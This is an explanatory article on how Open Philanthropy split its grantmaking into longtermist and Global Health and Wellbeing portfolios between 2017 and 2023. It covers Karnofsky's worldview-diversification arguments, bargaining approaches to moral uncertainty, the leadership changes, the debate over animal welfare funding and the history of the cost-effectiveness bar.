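# Open Philanthropy's division into longtermist and global health portfolios, 2017 to 2023

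## Why did Open Philanthropy decline to back only its best guess?

Open Philanthropy is an American grantmaker that advises Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, on how to give away most of their fortune. It took the name Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Between 2017 and 2023 it came to run its grants as two portfolios. The longtermist portfolio paid for work on the risks of advanced AI, on biosecurity, and on growing the community working on such problems, in the hope of improving civilisation's long-run prospects. The Global Health and Wellbeing portfolio (GHW) paid for work that helps people and animals alive now or soon. Each portfolio had its own leader and its own standard for choosing grants, and the organisation did not try to rank all its grants on one scale.

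Open Philanthropy grew out of GiveWell, a charity evaluator that Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld founded in 2007 to find charities with strong evidence behind them. In 2011 GiveWell started a side project, GiveWell Labs, to look at causes with thinner evidence and larger possible gains. GiveWell joined forces with Good Ventures, a foundation Moskovitz and Tuna had set up, and their joint effort became the Open Philanthropy Project in 2014 and an independent organisation in 2017. Good Ventures makes the final decision on most of the money. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) puts the total for 2025 at over $1 billion, the most in the organisation's history.

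In *Worldview Diversification*, Karnofsky (2016) explained why people who had made their name by comparing charities would not compare everything. He defined a "worldview" as a set of highly debatable beliefs that favours a certain kind of giving. These beliefs concern facts, morality and method, such as how far to trust a rough calculation, and the three are often hard to separate. Worldview diversification means putting significant resources behind each worldview that the funder finds highly plausible. The definition does not specify how large each share should be.

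### Hens and bed nets

Karnofsky began with the case against his own policy. GiveWell estimated that the Against Malaria Foundation, which supplies insecticide-treated bed nets, could save a year of human life for about $100. Open Philanthropy estimated that corporate campaigns, in which advocates press food companies to give up eggs from caged hens, spared over 200 hens from cages per dollar. If each hen gains two years of life that is 25% better, a dollar buys 200 × 2 × 0.25 = 100 hen-years, at one cent each. The campaigns would then do 10,000 times as much good per dollar as the nets for someone who values a year of a hen's life as much as a year of a person's, but no good at all for someone who thinks hens do not suffer in a way that matters.

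Even on a middle view, where a person counts for 10 to 100 times as much as a hen, the campaigns still come out 100 to 1,000 times better. The two uses of money are equally good only if a person counts for about 10,000 hens, and Karnofsky thought it unlikely that the right ratio would be close to that. So one of them is probably far better than the other. It then seems that a funder who wants to do the most good in expectation should back a worldview that looks 10,000 times better than its rivals, even if it has only a 1–10% chance of being right.

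Karnofsky also could not justify diversifying as investors do, by the need to avoid ruin. A foundation that backs a mistaken idea wastes its money but suffers nothing comparable to bankruptcy. He wanted Open Philanthropy to be risk neutral in the sense that it would care about the expected amount of good and accept a real chance of doing none. He therefore had to show either that spreading the money does more good in expectation, or that something is wrong with how the good is counted.

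### Karnofsky's replies

His replies depend on two conditions. The funder must be deeply unsure which worldview is the most reasonable, and each worldview must offer steeply diminishing returns. On returns, his guess was that tens of millions of dollars a year could fund the best opportunities in a field like farm animal welfare or AI risk, and that past this point ten times the money would do only about twice the good. (He exempted some causes. Cash transfers to the global poor can absorb a great deal before returns fall.)

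Suppose there are ten worldviews, one of them five times as good as each of the other nine, and let X be the good that a given sum does under one of the nine. Giving each worldview that sum does 5X of good under the best and 9X under the rest, for a total of 14X. Putting all ten sums behind the best does only twice as much good as one sum would, or 10X. Spreading therefore does 1.4 times as much good, even though the funder knows which worldview is best. Karnofsky then supposed that the estimates contain mistakes, so that one of the ten, nobody knows which, is really worth 1,000X and another is worth nothing. Spreading now yields at least 1,008X, because the funder is certain to fund the 1,000X worldview, while concentrating yields about 208X on average.

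Karnofsky conceded that spreading money works only for worldviews of reasonably similar expected value, and that an advantage of orders of magnitude probably outweighs diminishing returns. On his figures, if the best of ten worldviews is *b* times as good as each of the others, concentrating yields 2*b* and spreading equally yields *b* + 9. Concentrating is therefore better once *b* exceeds 9, which is less than one order of magnitude. The hens were ahead by a factor of 10,000. If returns fall at the same rate at every scale (an assumption Karnofsky did not make), the best plan in his ten-worldview example is to give the leading worldview ten times as much as each rival, a little over half of the money, rather than an equal share. That plan yields about 15.7X.

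So diminishing returns alone cannot resolve the hen example. The answer comes from a prior judgement, which Karnofsky openly acknowledged, that the 10,000 should not be taken at face value. Once he accounted for his doubts about modelling expected value at all, he tended to think of the plausible worldviews as "in the same ballpark of expected value". He contrasted himself with people who would bet on the far future even if they thought the arguments for doing so had a 99% chance of being misguided. He wrote that his own uncertainty was of a different kind, which he found difficult to model formally. The post gives someone who trusts the explicit numbers little reason to change their mind.

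Karnofsky's next argument does not require comparing the worldviews. He imagined them as people whose values differ so deeply that no amount of learning would bring them to agree. They must decide together how to use resources before any of them knows who will be rich, behind what Karnofsky, adapting John Rawls, called a veil of ignorance. They might agree that whoever ends up with vastly more than the others will fund everyone's most important causes up to the point of diminishing returns. If ten times the money does twice the good, a rich person who gives away nine tenths of a fortune still does half as much good by their own standards, while the others gain enormously. Each would therefore accept the agreement, and a funder who is unsure which of them to side with should honour it. Karnofsky called this a rough outline. Because the argument appeals to fairness, a funder devoted purely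 to maximising good could reject it, although he thought it a sound heuristic even for people who judge actions only by their results.

The other arguments are practical. It takes years to hire staff and learn a field, so a funder with people in several fields can expand quickly if its best guess changes. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016), published three months earlier, Karnofsky described how he had himself gone from sceptic to advocate on funding AI risk work and on funding the organisations of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Working in several fields also makes the organisation useful to other donors, many of whom share its basic values but not its best guess. Karnofsky added that lessons carry over from one field to another, that outsiders find it easier to understand the motives of a funder that supports some familiar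 causes, and that ten long shots test a funder's judgement better than one.

These are decent reasons to keep a serious programme in each field, but they don't help much in deciding how large it should be, since a modest programme already secures most of the option value. Karnofsky advised against the policy for an individual giving $100,000 a year, and for anyone highly confident that one cause is far better than the rest.

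### Doubts about a common unit

In 2016 the organisation had enough money for every grant that looked strong by the standards of its own field, so it did not yet have to decide how large each share should be. It expected to give much more in later years. In January 2018 Open Philanthropy published an update, again by Karnofsky, on how it might divide its capital into "buckets", each to be spent by one worldview's standards. The three worldviews were long-termist, near-termist counting only humans, and near-termist including animals. Karnofsky tentatively suggested percentages, with at least half for the long term. He added to the earlier argument mainly by explaining why a single metric might be the wrong tool.

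The obvious way to handle uncertainty about how much chickens matter is to average the possible values, weighted by their probability. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that a chicken counts for 1% as much as a human, and a 50% chance that it counts for nothing, would value a chicken at 0.5% of a human. Helping 300,000 chickens would then be better than helping 1,000 people, but helping 100,000 chickens would not.

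But the result depends on the unit. Suppose value is measured in human lives improved, with only a 10% credence in the animal-inclusive view. A chicken is worth at least 1% of a human on that view and nothing on the human-centric view, so on average it is worth at least 0.1%. At the prices in the hen example, where a dollar buys 10,000 times as many hen-years as human years, the campaigns do at least ten times as much expected good per dollar as the nets. If value is instead measured in chicken lives improved, a human is worth at most 100 chickens on the animal-inclusive view and an astronomical number on the human-centric view. If that number is a million, for illustration, even a 10% credence in the *human-centric* view makes a human worth about 100,000 chickens on average, and the nets do more expected good per dollar. Karnofsky found the human unit more intuitive but knew of no principle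 for choosing it. The two views may be "philosophically incommensurable", meaning that no conversion rate between them exists.

Karnofsky saw a second difficulty with the method. One reason to ignore animals is distrust of this sort of calculation, in which a made-up moral weight directs millions of dollars. Including that distrust in the calculation as one more probability assumes that the distrust is mistaken. The same goes for distrust of speculation about the far future. Karnofsky put the chance at "easily over 10%" that he would one day believe that preventing extinction is worth at least a trillion times what a simple count of lives saved today implies. Multiplying those two numbers makes preventing extinction outweigh any near-term cause.

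In the update, Karnofsky also appealed to a more direct intuition, the "outlier opportunities" principle. Suppose a funder has $100 million to divide between cage-free campaigns and GiveWell's charities. The campaigns improve 1,000 chicken-years per dollar and the charities improve one human year per $500, so if a chicken counts 0.5% as much as a human, the campaigns are 2,500 times as cost-effective. The funder then finds a treatment for a rare disease that would improve two million human years for $1 million, and nobody else will fund it. The treatment is 1,000 times better than the usual ways of helping people, but less than half as good as the campaigns. Karnofsky thought there was a strong case for funding it anyway, because an ordinary sacrifice by the standards of one worldview would bring an extraordinary gain by the standards of another. He suggested that the first money spent under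 any worldview might often be an outlier, since it pays for staff and the very best grants, and that this would justify a minimum allocation to each worldview. He admitted that the claim is highly debatable in any particular case.

If no common unit exists, the worldviews can be treated as agents with different goals who must share a budget. The simplest fair solution is an even split, which Karnofsky considered "blunt and unprincipled" though useful as a starting point. Another defect is that the split depends on how the worldviews are counted. With equal shares for the three worldviews he named, the long-termist view gets a third of the money, but it gets half if the two near-termist views count as one.

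He thought each worldview's share should also reflect how plausible it is and how much is at stake if it is true. Agents can also make deals. Those who care about the long term might agree with those who care about the near term that the long-termist bucket will grow if the risk of civilisational collapse within a century turns out to be above one threshold, and shrink if it is below another. A "fairness agreement" is a deal that the agents never made but *would* have made before they knew the facts, and that the funder now enforces. If opportunities to reduce catastrophic risk look surprisingly good compared with a guess made in ignorance, the long-termist bucket gets more. A worldview could also get more under such an agreement if other philanthropists neglect it.

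Nobody knows what the imaginary parties would have guessed or where they would have set the thresholds, and a funder who already leans towards one worldview can easily find a hypothetical deal that favours it. Karnofsky wrote that the organisation had not settled on a process. Staff might fill in a shared spreadsheet with their credences and discuss their disagreements, but the funders of Good Ventures would make the final decision.

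### Is there a correct way to split?

Philosophers have studied a cleaner version of this problem, which they call moral uncertainty. They ask how one should act when one does not know which moral theory is true. The most popular answer is to maximise expected choiceworthiness, a view that William MacAskill, a philosopher and prominent effective altruist, has defended with several co-authors. An act's choiceworthiness according to a theory is the strength of the reasons that theory gives for doing it. One averages these strengths across theories, weighting each by one's credence in the theory, and picks the act with the highest average. Expected utility theory already treats uncertainty about facts this way, and MacAskill and his co-authors see no reason to treat moral uncertainty differently.

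That rule seldom favours a split. Lloyd, in *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, applied it to a donor whose position resembles Open Philanthropy's. She has 60% credence in a theory on which a dollar for global health does five times as much good as a dollar for future generations, and 40% credence in a theory on which the ratio is reversed. If *h* per cent of her money goes to global health, the expected choiceworthiness is 0.6(100 + 4*h*) + 0.4(500 − 4*h*), which equals 260 + 0.8*h*. This is highest when *h* is 100, so under the rule she should give everything to global health. Diminishing returns can justify a split, as they did for Karnofsky, but the shares then depend partly on how returns diminish, and a 60:40 split would be a coincidence. The rule also requires the common unit that the 2018 update called into doubt.

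Bargaining theory comes closer to the picture of worldviews as agents. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, borrowed a solution from the mathematician John Nash. It raises each theory's gain over what it would get without an agreement to the power of one's credence in that theory, multiplies the results, and selects the option with the largest product. One of their examples is a donor choosing between poverty and animal welfare, who has credence *p* in the theory that favours poverty and gives that cause a share λ of his budget. If each theory's gain is proportional to the money its cause receives, and failure to agree would leave each with its worst outcome, the product is λ^*p* × (1 − λ)^(1 − *p*). This is largest when λ = *p*, so a donor with 60% credence in the poverty theory gives 60% of his budget to poverty. He needs no exchange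 rate between people and animals, because multiplying one theory's values by a constant doesn't change which λ maximises the product.

This is a definite split, but Greaves and Cotton-Barratt were not much impressed by it. Under the bargaining solution, a weighted coin toss that sends the *whole* budget to poverty with probability *p* is just as good, and they doubted that people who want to split would accept the toss. The answer also depends on how decisions are grouped. If two disputed choices come up separately, neither theory prevails on either one. If they come up together, each theory can concede the choice that matters less to it. A foundation faces the same problem when it decides whether to bargain over one year's budget or ten years' at once. In a 2019 draft, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively judged the approach inferior to at least one version of maximising expected choiceworthiness.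 In the published version, they found it neither obviously superior nor clearly inferior.

Lloyd's own proposal reaches proportional shares more directly. It treats each theory as *owning* a share of the donor's resources equal to her credence in it, and the theories trade only if both gain. Plant (2022) explored a similar idea in *Wheeling and dealing*. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, name Moskovitz and Tuna as donors who are apparently giving away billions in line with proportionality, and call Open Philanthropy's stated rationale "somewhat imprecise". Their theory also explains why moral theories would make deals. Suppose a donor is equally torn between a theory on which it is good to create happy people and one on which creating people is wrong. If she gave half her money to a fertility programme and half to contraception, the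 effects would cancel out. Both theories rate funding bed nets as better than doing nothing, so their representatives would agree to spend all the money on nets.

This rule yields definite shares, at least for donors who can put numbers on their credences, but it is less clear how much of it applies to Open Philanthropy. Lloyd's case concerns a donor who knows exactly what her money will do and is unsure only about morality. When the uncertainty is about facts, he regards proportional splitting as more like a bias. He cites investors who spread their savings evenly over whatever funds they are offered, and so end up mostly in bonds if most of the funds are bond funds. Open Philanthropy's worldviews mix moral doubts with factual and methodological ones. For example, whether grants can reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe is largely a question of fact, and the case for proportional shares does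 not obviously extend to it.

Greaves, Thomas and colleagues (2024) give a related warning in *On the desire to make a difference*. They distinguish wanting the world to be better from wanting to make a difference oneself, and show that the second desire, combined with risk aversion, can lead many donors to make choices that are collectively worse for the world. Karnofsky had disclaimed risk aversion, so the warning does not apply to his main arguments. His hope that a broad portfolio would contain at least one visible success is closer to the reasoning they warn about, although he valued such successes mainly as evidence about the funder's judgement.

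By December 2025 the organisation had published a new explainer, Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification*, which keeps the policy but reorders the arguments for it. Incommensurability, the lack of a common scale for comparing worldviews, now comes first as the "most compelling" case. Expected value and diminishing returns come second, as an argument that would hold even if a common scale existed, followed by option value and shared lessons. The explainer omits the veil of ignorance, the outlier principle and the fairness agreements. It now lists four worldviews: global health and wellbeing, global catastrophic risk, scientific and technological progress, and an animal-inclusive one.

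Coefficient Giving acknowledges that incommensurability is philosophically controversial and that the policy will not maximise impact by any single standard. It generally allocates money according to how credible it finds each worldview overall, which resembles the proportional rule. But it publishes no credences and says it has no "precise formula" for balancing worldviews.

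## How did several worldviews become two portfolios with two chiefs?

In the 2018 update, Karnofsky also gave provisional figures for the buckets. Open Philanthropy expected to recommend at least 50% of its available capital for long-termist buckets and about 10% for "straightforward charity", which would mean GiveWell's recommendations for the near future. Policy work and scientific research would each get at least $50 million a year for five years or more. Farm animal welfare would keep at least its existing budget, but Karnofsky named no percentage and called its growth "a very open question".

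Only some of these buckets stood for worldviews. Two disputes, over how much the far future matters and whether animals count, allow four combinations of views. Karnofsky merged the two long-termist combinations because he thought both could use the same measure, the odds that civilisation eventually becomes highly enlightened, empowered and robust. That left three worldviews. The money for science and policy would instead pay for expertise useful under any worldview.

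Karnofsky found straightforward charity harder to justify and admitted that he had no fully satisfying reason for funding it. He wanted some of the money to go to giving that anyone would recognise as a serious attempt to help the less fortunate. A near-termist bucket for humans might not guarantee this, since it could also fund unconventional projects. He trusted people more when they made real sacrifices to help others in plain ways, and he thought that if he were less immersed in AI risk, he would distrust a funder that did none of this. His fellow board members shared the intuition but mostly not his explanation; they worried more about deceiving themselves when so much of the work was so ambitious. Karnofsky thought less than 1% was clearly too little and more than 50% clearly too much, and settled on something like 10%.

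Open Philanthropy immediately used this percentage to set a grant. Half of it was a fixed 5% of each year's giving. The other half was 5% of all available capital, which GiveWell could draw on at its own pace. The options ranged from spending it all in five years to making it last more than fifty, and GiveWell chose nearly the fastest. After subtracting other money already set aside for GiveWell, and checking that the change from the previous year was not too abrupt, Open Philanthropy set the 2017 grant to GiveWell's top charities at $75 million.

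The organisation also stopped using a single benchmark for all its grants. It had in principle compared every grant with one "last dollar", the least valuable grant it ever expected to make in any field. Now it would compare each grant only with the last dollar in the same bucket. Staff who worked across causes would recommend how much each bucket got, and specialists would choose the grants, with budgets stable enough for them to plan. Since a long-termist grant no longer had to be better value than bed nets, the people judging one did not need to know much about the other.

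### Two chief executives

In June 2021 the organisation promoted Alexander Berger, one of its co-founders, to co-chief executive alongside Karnofsky. Berger was already leading most of the work aimed at verifiable results within people's lifetimes, while Karnofsky had increasingly focused on the long-run future. *Open Philanthropy's New Co-CEO*, by Karnofsky, described the promotion as a way to formalise that division of labour. Both men reported directly to the board.

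Karnofsky kept AI risk, biosecurity and pandemic preparedness, and efforts to get more people working to safeguard the long-run future. Berger oversaw global health and development (including funding for GiveWell's charities), scientific research, farm animal welfare and criminal justice reform. He also led the researchers looking for new causes. Scientific research and criminal justice reform, which the 2018 plan had justified largely on practical grounds, were now on the near-termist side.

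Karnofsky named three differences between the teams. Berger's team gave more weight to evidence, precedent and track record, though it also made long-shot grants for policy advocacy and scientific research. The longtermist team often worked on problems where all three were thin. Berger's team could also expect recognisable results within about ten years and change course in response. The longtermist team could follow intermediate signs of progress, but some key premises of its work might not become clear for decades. Finally, the longtermist team judged a grant by how much it raised the probability of a very long-lasting, positive future, while Berger's team judged it by how much it added to health, in units such as life-years, or to wellbeing.

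In 2018 Karnofsky defined the near-termist view mainly by which benefits count. A near-termist might consider only good that could in principle be observed within about 50 years, or cap the benefits to future generations at 10 to 100 times the number of people alive today. By 2021 he was describing the work in Berger's portfolio without any such limit. Someone who cares a great deal about future generations but doubts that a funder can predict its effects on them could work happily there.

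Open Philanthropy dropped "near-termist", which had replaced "short-termist", partly because Karnofsky thought it wrongly implied that the work placed no value on future generations. After surveys of people inside and outside the organisation, staff settled on "Global Health and Wellbeing", which names the outcomes they were trying to improve.

### One chief executive and another new name

The two-chief arrangement lasted about two years. Karnofsky, Berger, Tuna and Moskovitz had been discussing since 2018 how the organisation could run without Karnofsky. Berger's promotion, which put him in charge of more than half of the staff and the giving, was a step towards that. In *Taking a leave of absence from Open Philanthropy*, Karnofsky (2023) announced in February that he would take at least three months' leave from 8 March to explore working directly on AI safety. He planned to begin with safety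 standards for AI companies, because he thought transformative AI might arrive within the decade.

Berger ran the organisation alone in the meantime, and in July the board made him sole chief executive (Karnofsky, 2023, *Alexander Berger is Now Sole CEO of Open Philanthropy*). Karnofsky became Director of AI Strategy and left the following April. Emily Oehlsen, who had joined in 2021, became managing director in charge of GHW. By March 2024, Howie Lempel, an early employee who had returned after seven years away, was interim head of the other portfolio. Each portfolio still had its own leader, but both leaders now reported to Berger.

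One reader of the February announcement asked whether longtermist giving might shrink under a chief executive who favoured GHW. Moskovitz replied that this oversimplified Berger's views, and that he, Tuna, Karnofsky and Berger had always decided together how to divide the money. In *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024*, Berger (2024) noted that Open Philanthropy only recommends grants and does not ultimately control Moskovitz and Tuna's money. He added that the couple had become more involved, so some decisions that staff had recently made alone would now reflect their input.

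In the same reply, Moskovitz wrote that the organisation was spending too little on existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparable, permanent disaster) "even without longtermism math". The longtermist portfolio soon took a name that fits this view. Berger still called it "Longtermism" in May 2023, but by November Open Philanthropy was recruiting for a Global Catastrophic Risks (GCR) team, "formerly known as the Longtermism team". In its recruitment post, Open Philanthropy noted that the programme for growing the community had also changed its name, from "Effective Altruism Community Growth (Longtermism)" to "Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building". The portfolio was now named after the disasters it was meant to prevent instead of a philosophical reason for the work, and people can want to prevent those disasters without being longtermists. Karnofsky had observed in 2018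 that a large enough reduction in catastrophic risk could be worth paying for on behalf of the present generation alone.

Other effective altruist organisations were changing their language in the same way, and Barnes (2023), in *Tom Barnes's Quick takes*, guessed that they were doing so almost entirely for public relations. He objected that the new term blurs a distinction on which longtermism depends. A disaster that kills 99% of people and one that kills everyone are both global catastrophes, but a longtermist may think extinction vastly worse because nobody is left to recover. He also saw a difficulty in justifying the work by its benefits to people alive today. If preventing catastrophes is the best way to help them, which Barnes doubted, one can choose between that work and global health by comparing cost-effectiveness rather than worldviews, and this weakens the case for separate buckets.

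Claire Zabel of Open Philanthropy replied that for her the name change "isn't mostly a PR thing". She had drafted the case for it in summer 2022 and shared it privately. She thought many people doing outreach in the name of longtermism were actually worried about AI or other catastrophes, and that it made sense to say so. Her growing belief that advanced AI might come soon strengthened this preference. These were her own reasons, and they do not establish why the organisation changed the name.

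### The plan and the spending

In 2018, Open Philanthropy planned to reserve at least half of the capital for the long term. Berger (2023) reported in *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023* that about 70% of total funding through 2022 had gone to Global Health and Wellbeing areas and 30% to longtermist areas.

The 30% is a share of the money already granted, while the 50% was a share of all available capital, which the organisation expected to spend over decades, with giving peaking perhaps ten or more years later. Under the 2018 rules, a long-termist bucket that could not find grants better than its own last dollar was supposed to save its money. A low long-termist share of early spending is therefore compatible with the plan, although Berger's figures do not show how much capital the organisation was holding back for each side.

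Berger said that the size and number of good opportunities had mostly limited longtermist spending. Moskovitz told the reader that in 2022 the organisation had not reached its "full theoretical budget" for existential risk, which supports Berger's explanation. Berger had also said in 2021 that the longtermist team was spending well below its budget because it did not know where to put the money. These accounts agree, but they all come from people who were deciding how to spend the money. The supply of good grants also depends partly on the funder, which decides which grants count as good and how many people to hire to look for them. When the organisation set out to expand its GCR work in 2023, it began with a large hiring round.

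GHW had no such shortage, since GiveWell's charities could absorb large sums. Open Philanthropy allocated $350 million to them for 2022, and recommended a little over $650 million in grants in total that year. The two figures are only roughly comparable, because some of an allocation can turn into grants in a later year. Karnofsky had wanted to guarantee this bucket at least 10%, and it had become the largest item in the budget. By then, Berger wrote, the longtermist fields had matured enough to use more money, and the fall in the organisation's assets during 2022 made the portfolios compete more directly, so he and his colleagues decided to review the split.

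### Animals inside the health portfolio

The division into two portfolios left the animal-inclusive worldview of 2018 without its own. From 2021, farm animal welfare and human health were under the same leader and the same portfolio name, and the headline figure of 70% covered both.

In 2023 Ariel Simnegar, an outsider who did not work professionally on animal welfare, calculated that Open Philanthropy had given animal welfare an average of 17% of its near-termist funding each year. If that proportion held for all near-termist funding, which was 70% of the total, animal welfare had received about 12% of all the money. Simnegar argued that it should get a majority of near-termist funding, phased in over several years.

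The argument used research that Open Philanthropy had funded. In 2021 it gave $315,500 to Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, for work on moral weights, which express how much an animal's welfare matters relative to a human's. With Rethink's weights, the average campaign against cages for hens was about 1,000 times as cost-effective as GiveWell's top charities. Even if an additional dollar did only a tenth as much good as the average one, the campaigns would still be about 100 times as cost-effective.

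Rethink's estimates assume that welfare consists only of pleasure and pain, and that equal amounts of welfare matter equally in any species. Simnegar argued that rejecting either assumption would not justify the existing split. If pleasure and pain make up just 1% of what matters in a human life, a 1,000-fold lead shrinks to tenfold. The same happens if a human's welfare counts 100 times as much as the same amount of a chicken's. But the 1,000-fold lead is for the average campaign, and a funder deciding where to move money needs the value of the next dollar. Simnegar cautiously put the lead for that dollar at 100-fold, which either discount alone would erase. Simnegar considered discounts this large implausible, and the case depends more on that judgement with a 100-fold lead than with a 1,000-fold one.

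Simnegar also compared animals with AI. In 2017, 2019 and 2021, Open Philanthropy had given most of its longtermist money to reducing the risk of an AI catastrophe, although many thoughtful people doubt that danger. Controversy about the cause had evidently not prevented it from receiving a majority of that money. In a 2019 survey, the average leader in effective altruism wanted 12.8% of the movement's resources to go to farmed and wild animals and 10.7% to global health.

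Replying for Open Philanthropy, Emily Oehlsen disclosed that human-centred work and farm animal welfare each had their own rough bar for funding. The organisation tried to make the last grants within each area equally valuable, and used something more like worldview diversification to divide money between the areas. So GHW was a single portfolio on the organisation chart but had two standards for choosing grants, much as planned in 2018.

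Oehlsen also disputed the size of the gap. Open Philanthropy estimated that the cost-effectiveness of the next animal grant and the next human one differed by "within one order of magnitude, not three", a difference she considered well within the margin of error. She thought the next animal grant was about a fifth as cost-effective as the average in the analysis Simnegar relied on, because campaigners had taken many of the best opportunities since 2016. Open Philanthropy also assumed a narrower range between the worst and best lives a chicken can have, and used lower moral weights than Rethink's. She pointed out that a 1,000-fold lead would make moving a chicken from the old farming conditions to the reformed ones for 0.85 years worth a whole year of human life.

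A fifth of 1,000 is 200, so the remaining assumptions must shrink the gap at least another twentyfold to bring it within a factor of ten. Oehlsen did not publish those assumptions; she was wary that people would read too much into uncertain numbers. The organisation's moral weights came partly from past work by Luke Muehlhauser, a staff member. Another commenter quoted Muehlhauser, who in 2022 had called his published guesses "extremely made up" and said it would not be hard to produce more reasonable ones.

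Rethink's numbers also have the problem of units that Karnofsky had raised in 2018. Carl Shulman, a researcher whom the Rethink report had not persuaded, thought moral weight might rise steeply with the amount of computation in a brain. That possibility dominates the average if one fixes the small animal's value, but has little effect on it if one fixes the human's, as Rethink had done. Shulman thought this choice had largely determined the conclusion in advance. Rethink's researchers replied that the opposite hypothesis is also possible, since an intelligent animal may have less biological need for intense pain. They promised to think further about how much the problem affected their results.

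Shulman nevertheless favoured animal welfare over GHW's other grants at the margin, as Simnegar noted a year later in *Why I Still Think AW >> GH At The Margin*. He thought animal welfare was more neglected, because Open Philanthropy supplies a huge share of the world's funding for the most effective farm animal work but only a small share of global aid.

Oehlsen's reply combined two defences that do not fit together easily. The size of the gap matters only if human and animal work share a common scale, and if they do, an animal grant that is even several times better would ordinarily be a reason to move money. She acknowledged that the organisation had not decided whether to try to equalise returns between the two areas. If it decided to, and the differences proved large, she expected the allocation to change, though only after ample notice to staff. She said they would think more about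 the question in 2024. Berger's review, published that March, discussed the balance between GHW and GCR at length, but a reader commenting on Open Philanthropy's forum copy complained that it again left out the balance between animals and people.

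## How did each portfolio decide what was good enough to fund?

A funder with more money than it can spend well in one year has to choose between making a grant now and saving for a better one. Open Philanthropy used a "last-dollar" rule, under which a portfolio made a grant if it would do more good per dollar than the last dollar that portfolio would spend, and otherwise kept the money.

Berger and Favaloro (2022), in *Update on Our Planned Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommended Charities in 2022*, described how a funder with perfect foresight would choose its grants. The funder lists every grant it could make over the next 50 years and discounts the cost of later ones, since at a 7% return $1 million set aside now pays for $1.07 million of grants next year. It then ranks the grants by cost-effectiveness and funds them from the top down until the money runs out. The bar is the cost-effectiveness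 of the last grant funded. If the funder loses assets, the money runs out further up the list and the bar rises.

Because nobody can write such a list, Berger and Favaloro relied on a rough simulation. They concluded that the bar should be set so that the funder spends about 8–10% of its remaining assets each year, counting only the assets meant for work like GiveWell's. GiveWell's charities could absorb hundreds of millions of dollars with only a slow fall in returns, so the least valuable grant GHW would ever make would probably go to one of them.

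### What the multiples mean

GHW measured grants against a dollar given to someone who earns $50,000 a year, which scores 1x. The organisation assumed that wellbeing rises with the logarithm of income, so a 1% raise is worth the same to everyone (Oehlsen 2024, *Philanthropic Cause Prioritization*). The value of an extra dollar is then inversely proportional to income, so a dollar is worth 100 times as much to someone earning $500 a year as to someone earning $50,000. Raising the incomes of *w* people by a proportion *z* for *y* years is worth $50,000 × *w* × *y* × ln(1 + *z*). Doubling one person's income for a year is therefore worth about $35,000, whatever they earned before, and raising 100 people's incomes by 1% for a year is worth about $50,000.

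Open Philanthropy based its first funding bar, in 2015, on cash transfers. The charity GiveDirectly gave money to very poor people, who lived on about $290 a year, while average income in the United States was about $34,000. Giving away $34,000 could double one average American's income for a year or, after 10% for overheads, the incomes of about 106 GiveDirectly recipients. Cash transfers therefore scored roughly 100x, compared with giving the same money to an average American. Open Philanthropy expected that it could give away very large sums this way at any time, so it saw no reason to fund anything worse. A grant for policy work that raised American incomes had to raise them by $100 for every dollar spent.

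By July 2019 this bar looked too lax, according to Open Philanthropy's *GiveWell's Top Charities Are (Increasingly) Hard to Beat*. In 2015 GiveWell had three top charities that it rated at 5 to 10 times as good as cash, and they could use about $145 million more in the short term. Open Philanthropy thought they might run out of room for more funding. By the end of 2018 there were seven, with room for $290 million, and the best unfilled gaps were about eight times as good as cash. Open Philanthropy's last dollar would probably go to charities like these, so it moved to a bar of "roughly 1,000x", a round number for a range of 500x to 1,500x.

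Comparing health with income requires a second exchange rate. Open Philanthropy had valued averting a DALY at $50,000, so a bar of 1,000x meant averting one for $50. In a technical update in November 2021, it doubled the value to $100,000, or two units of log income instead of one. Survey responses from families in rural Kenya and Ghana implied that they valued an extra year of life at 2.1 to 3.8 years of income. Studies elsewhere ranged from 0.62 years of income in rural Bangladesh to about seven in China. GiveWell's figure was 1.6, and Open Philanthropy did not want to stray far from it, partly because most of its life-saving grants went through GiveWell. Open Philanthropy conceded that any choice was "fairly arbitrary". It also began counting fewer DALYs for the death of a young child. A young child's death from malaria in Kenya now counted as 51 DALYs, whereas life tables would give 68.

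The bar stayed at 1,000x, but the units had changed. For GiveWell's usual mix of health and income gains, the 2019 bar would have been about 1,300x in the new units, so Open Philanthropy had lowered it by about 20%. It raised the bar to between 1,100x and 1,200x by July 2022. In 2023 it put the bar at slightly over 2,000x, mainly because it had less money for GHW and had found better uses for it. The figures from November 2021 onwards are comparable with one another, but those from 2015 and 2019 use the older scale. Converting each bar into a maximum price makes it possible to compare them across the two scales.

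| Date | Bar | Value of one DALY | Maximum price per DALY averted | Maximum price per child's death from malaria averted | Maximum price for raising 100 incomes by 1% for a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | about 1,000x | $50,000 | $50 | $3,400 | $50 |
| November 2021 | about 1,000x | $100,000 | $100 | $5,100 | $50 |
| July 2022 | 1,100x–1,200x | $100,000 | $83–91 | $4,250–4,640 | $42–45 |
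| 2023 | just over 2,000x | $100,000 | about $50 | about $2,550 | about $25 |

The limit for a programme that only averted DALYs was therefore $50 per DALY in both 2019 and 2023, even though the bar appeared to have doubled. The bar did double for programmes that only raised incomes.

These prices are imprecise. In 2021 Open Philanthropy was not confident that the bar, or the estimates it compared with the bar, were accurate to within a factor of two. *A philosophical review of Open Philanthropy's Cause Prioritisation Framework* (Plant, 2022) also points out that in practice the unit covers only two outcomes, more income and more years of life.

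### Criminal justice and the higher bar

When Open Philanthropy raised the bar in 2019, it reviewed its past grants for scientific research and for US policy on matters such as criminal justice, immigration and land use. It had made roughly 300 of these grants, worth almost $200 million. Staff had roughly estimated the cost-effectiveness of 33 of the largest, worth $73 million, before funding them. By those estimates, all 33 reached 100x, but only eight, worth about $32 million, reached 1,000x. One grant to the research project Target Malaria made up more than half of that $32 million.

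Even these estimates were probably too high, because programme officers did the calculations themselves, usually for grants they already wanted to make, and often left out obvious discounts such as diminishing returns. Open Philanthropy noted that one or two great successes could justify the whole portfolio, and the dollar-weighted average of the 33 estimates was modestly above 1,000x. Some people would also give more weight to helping fellow citizens than its unit of measurement does. Open Philanthropy valued the experience it gained from the work and planned no rapid changes.

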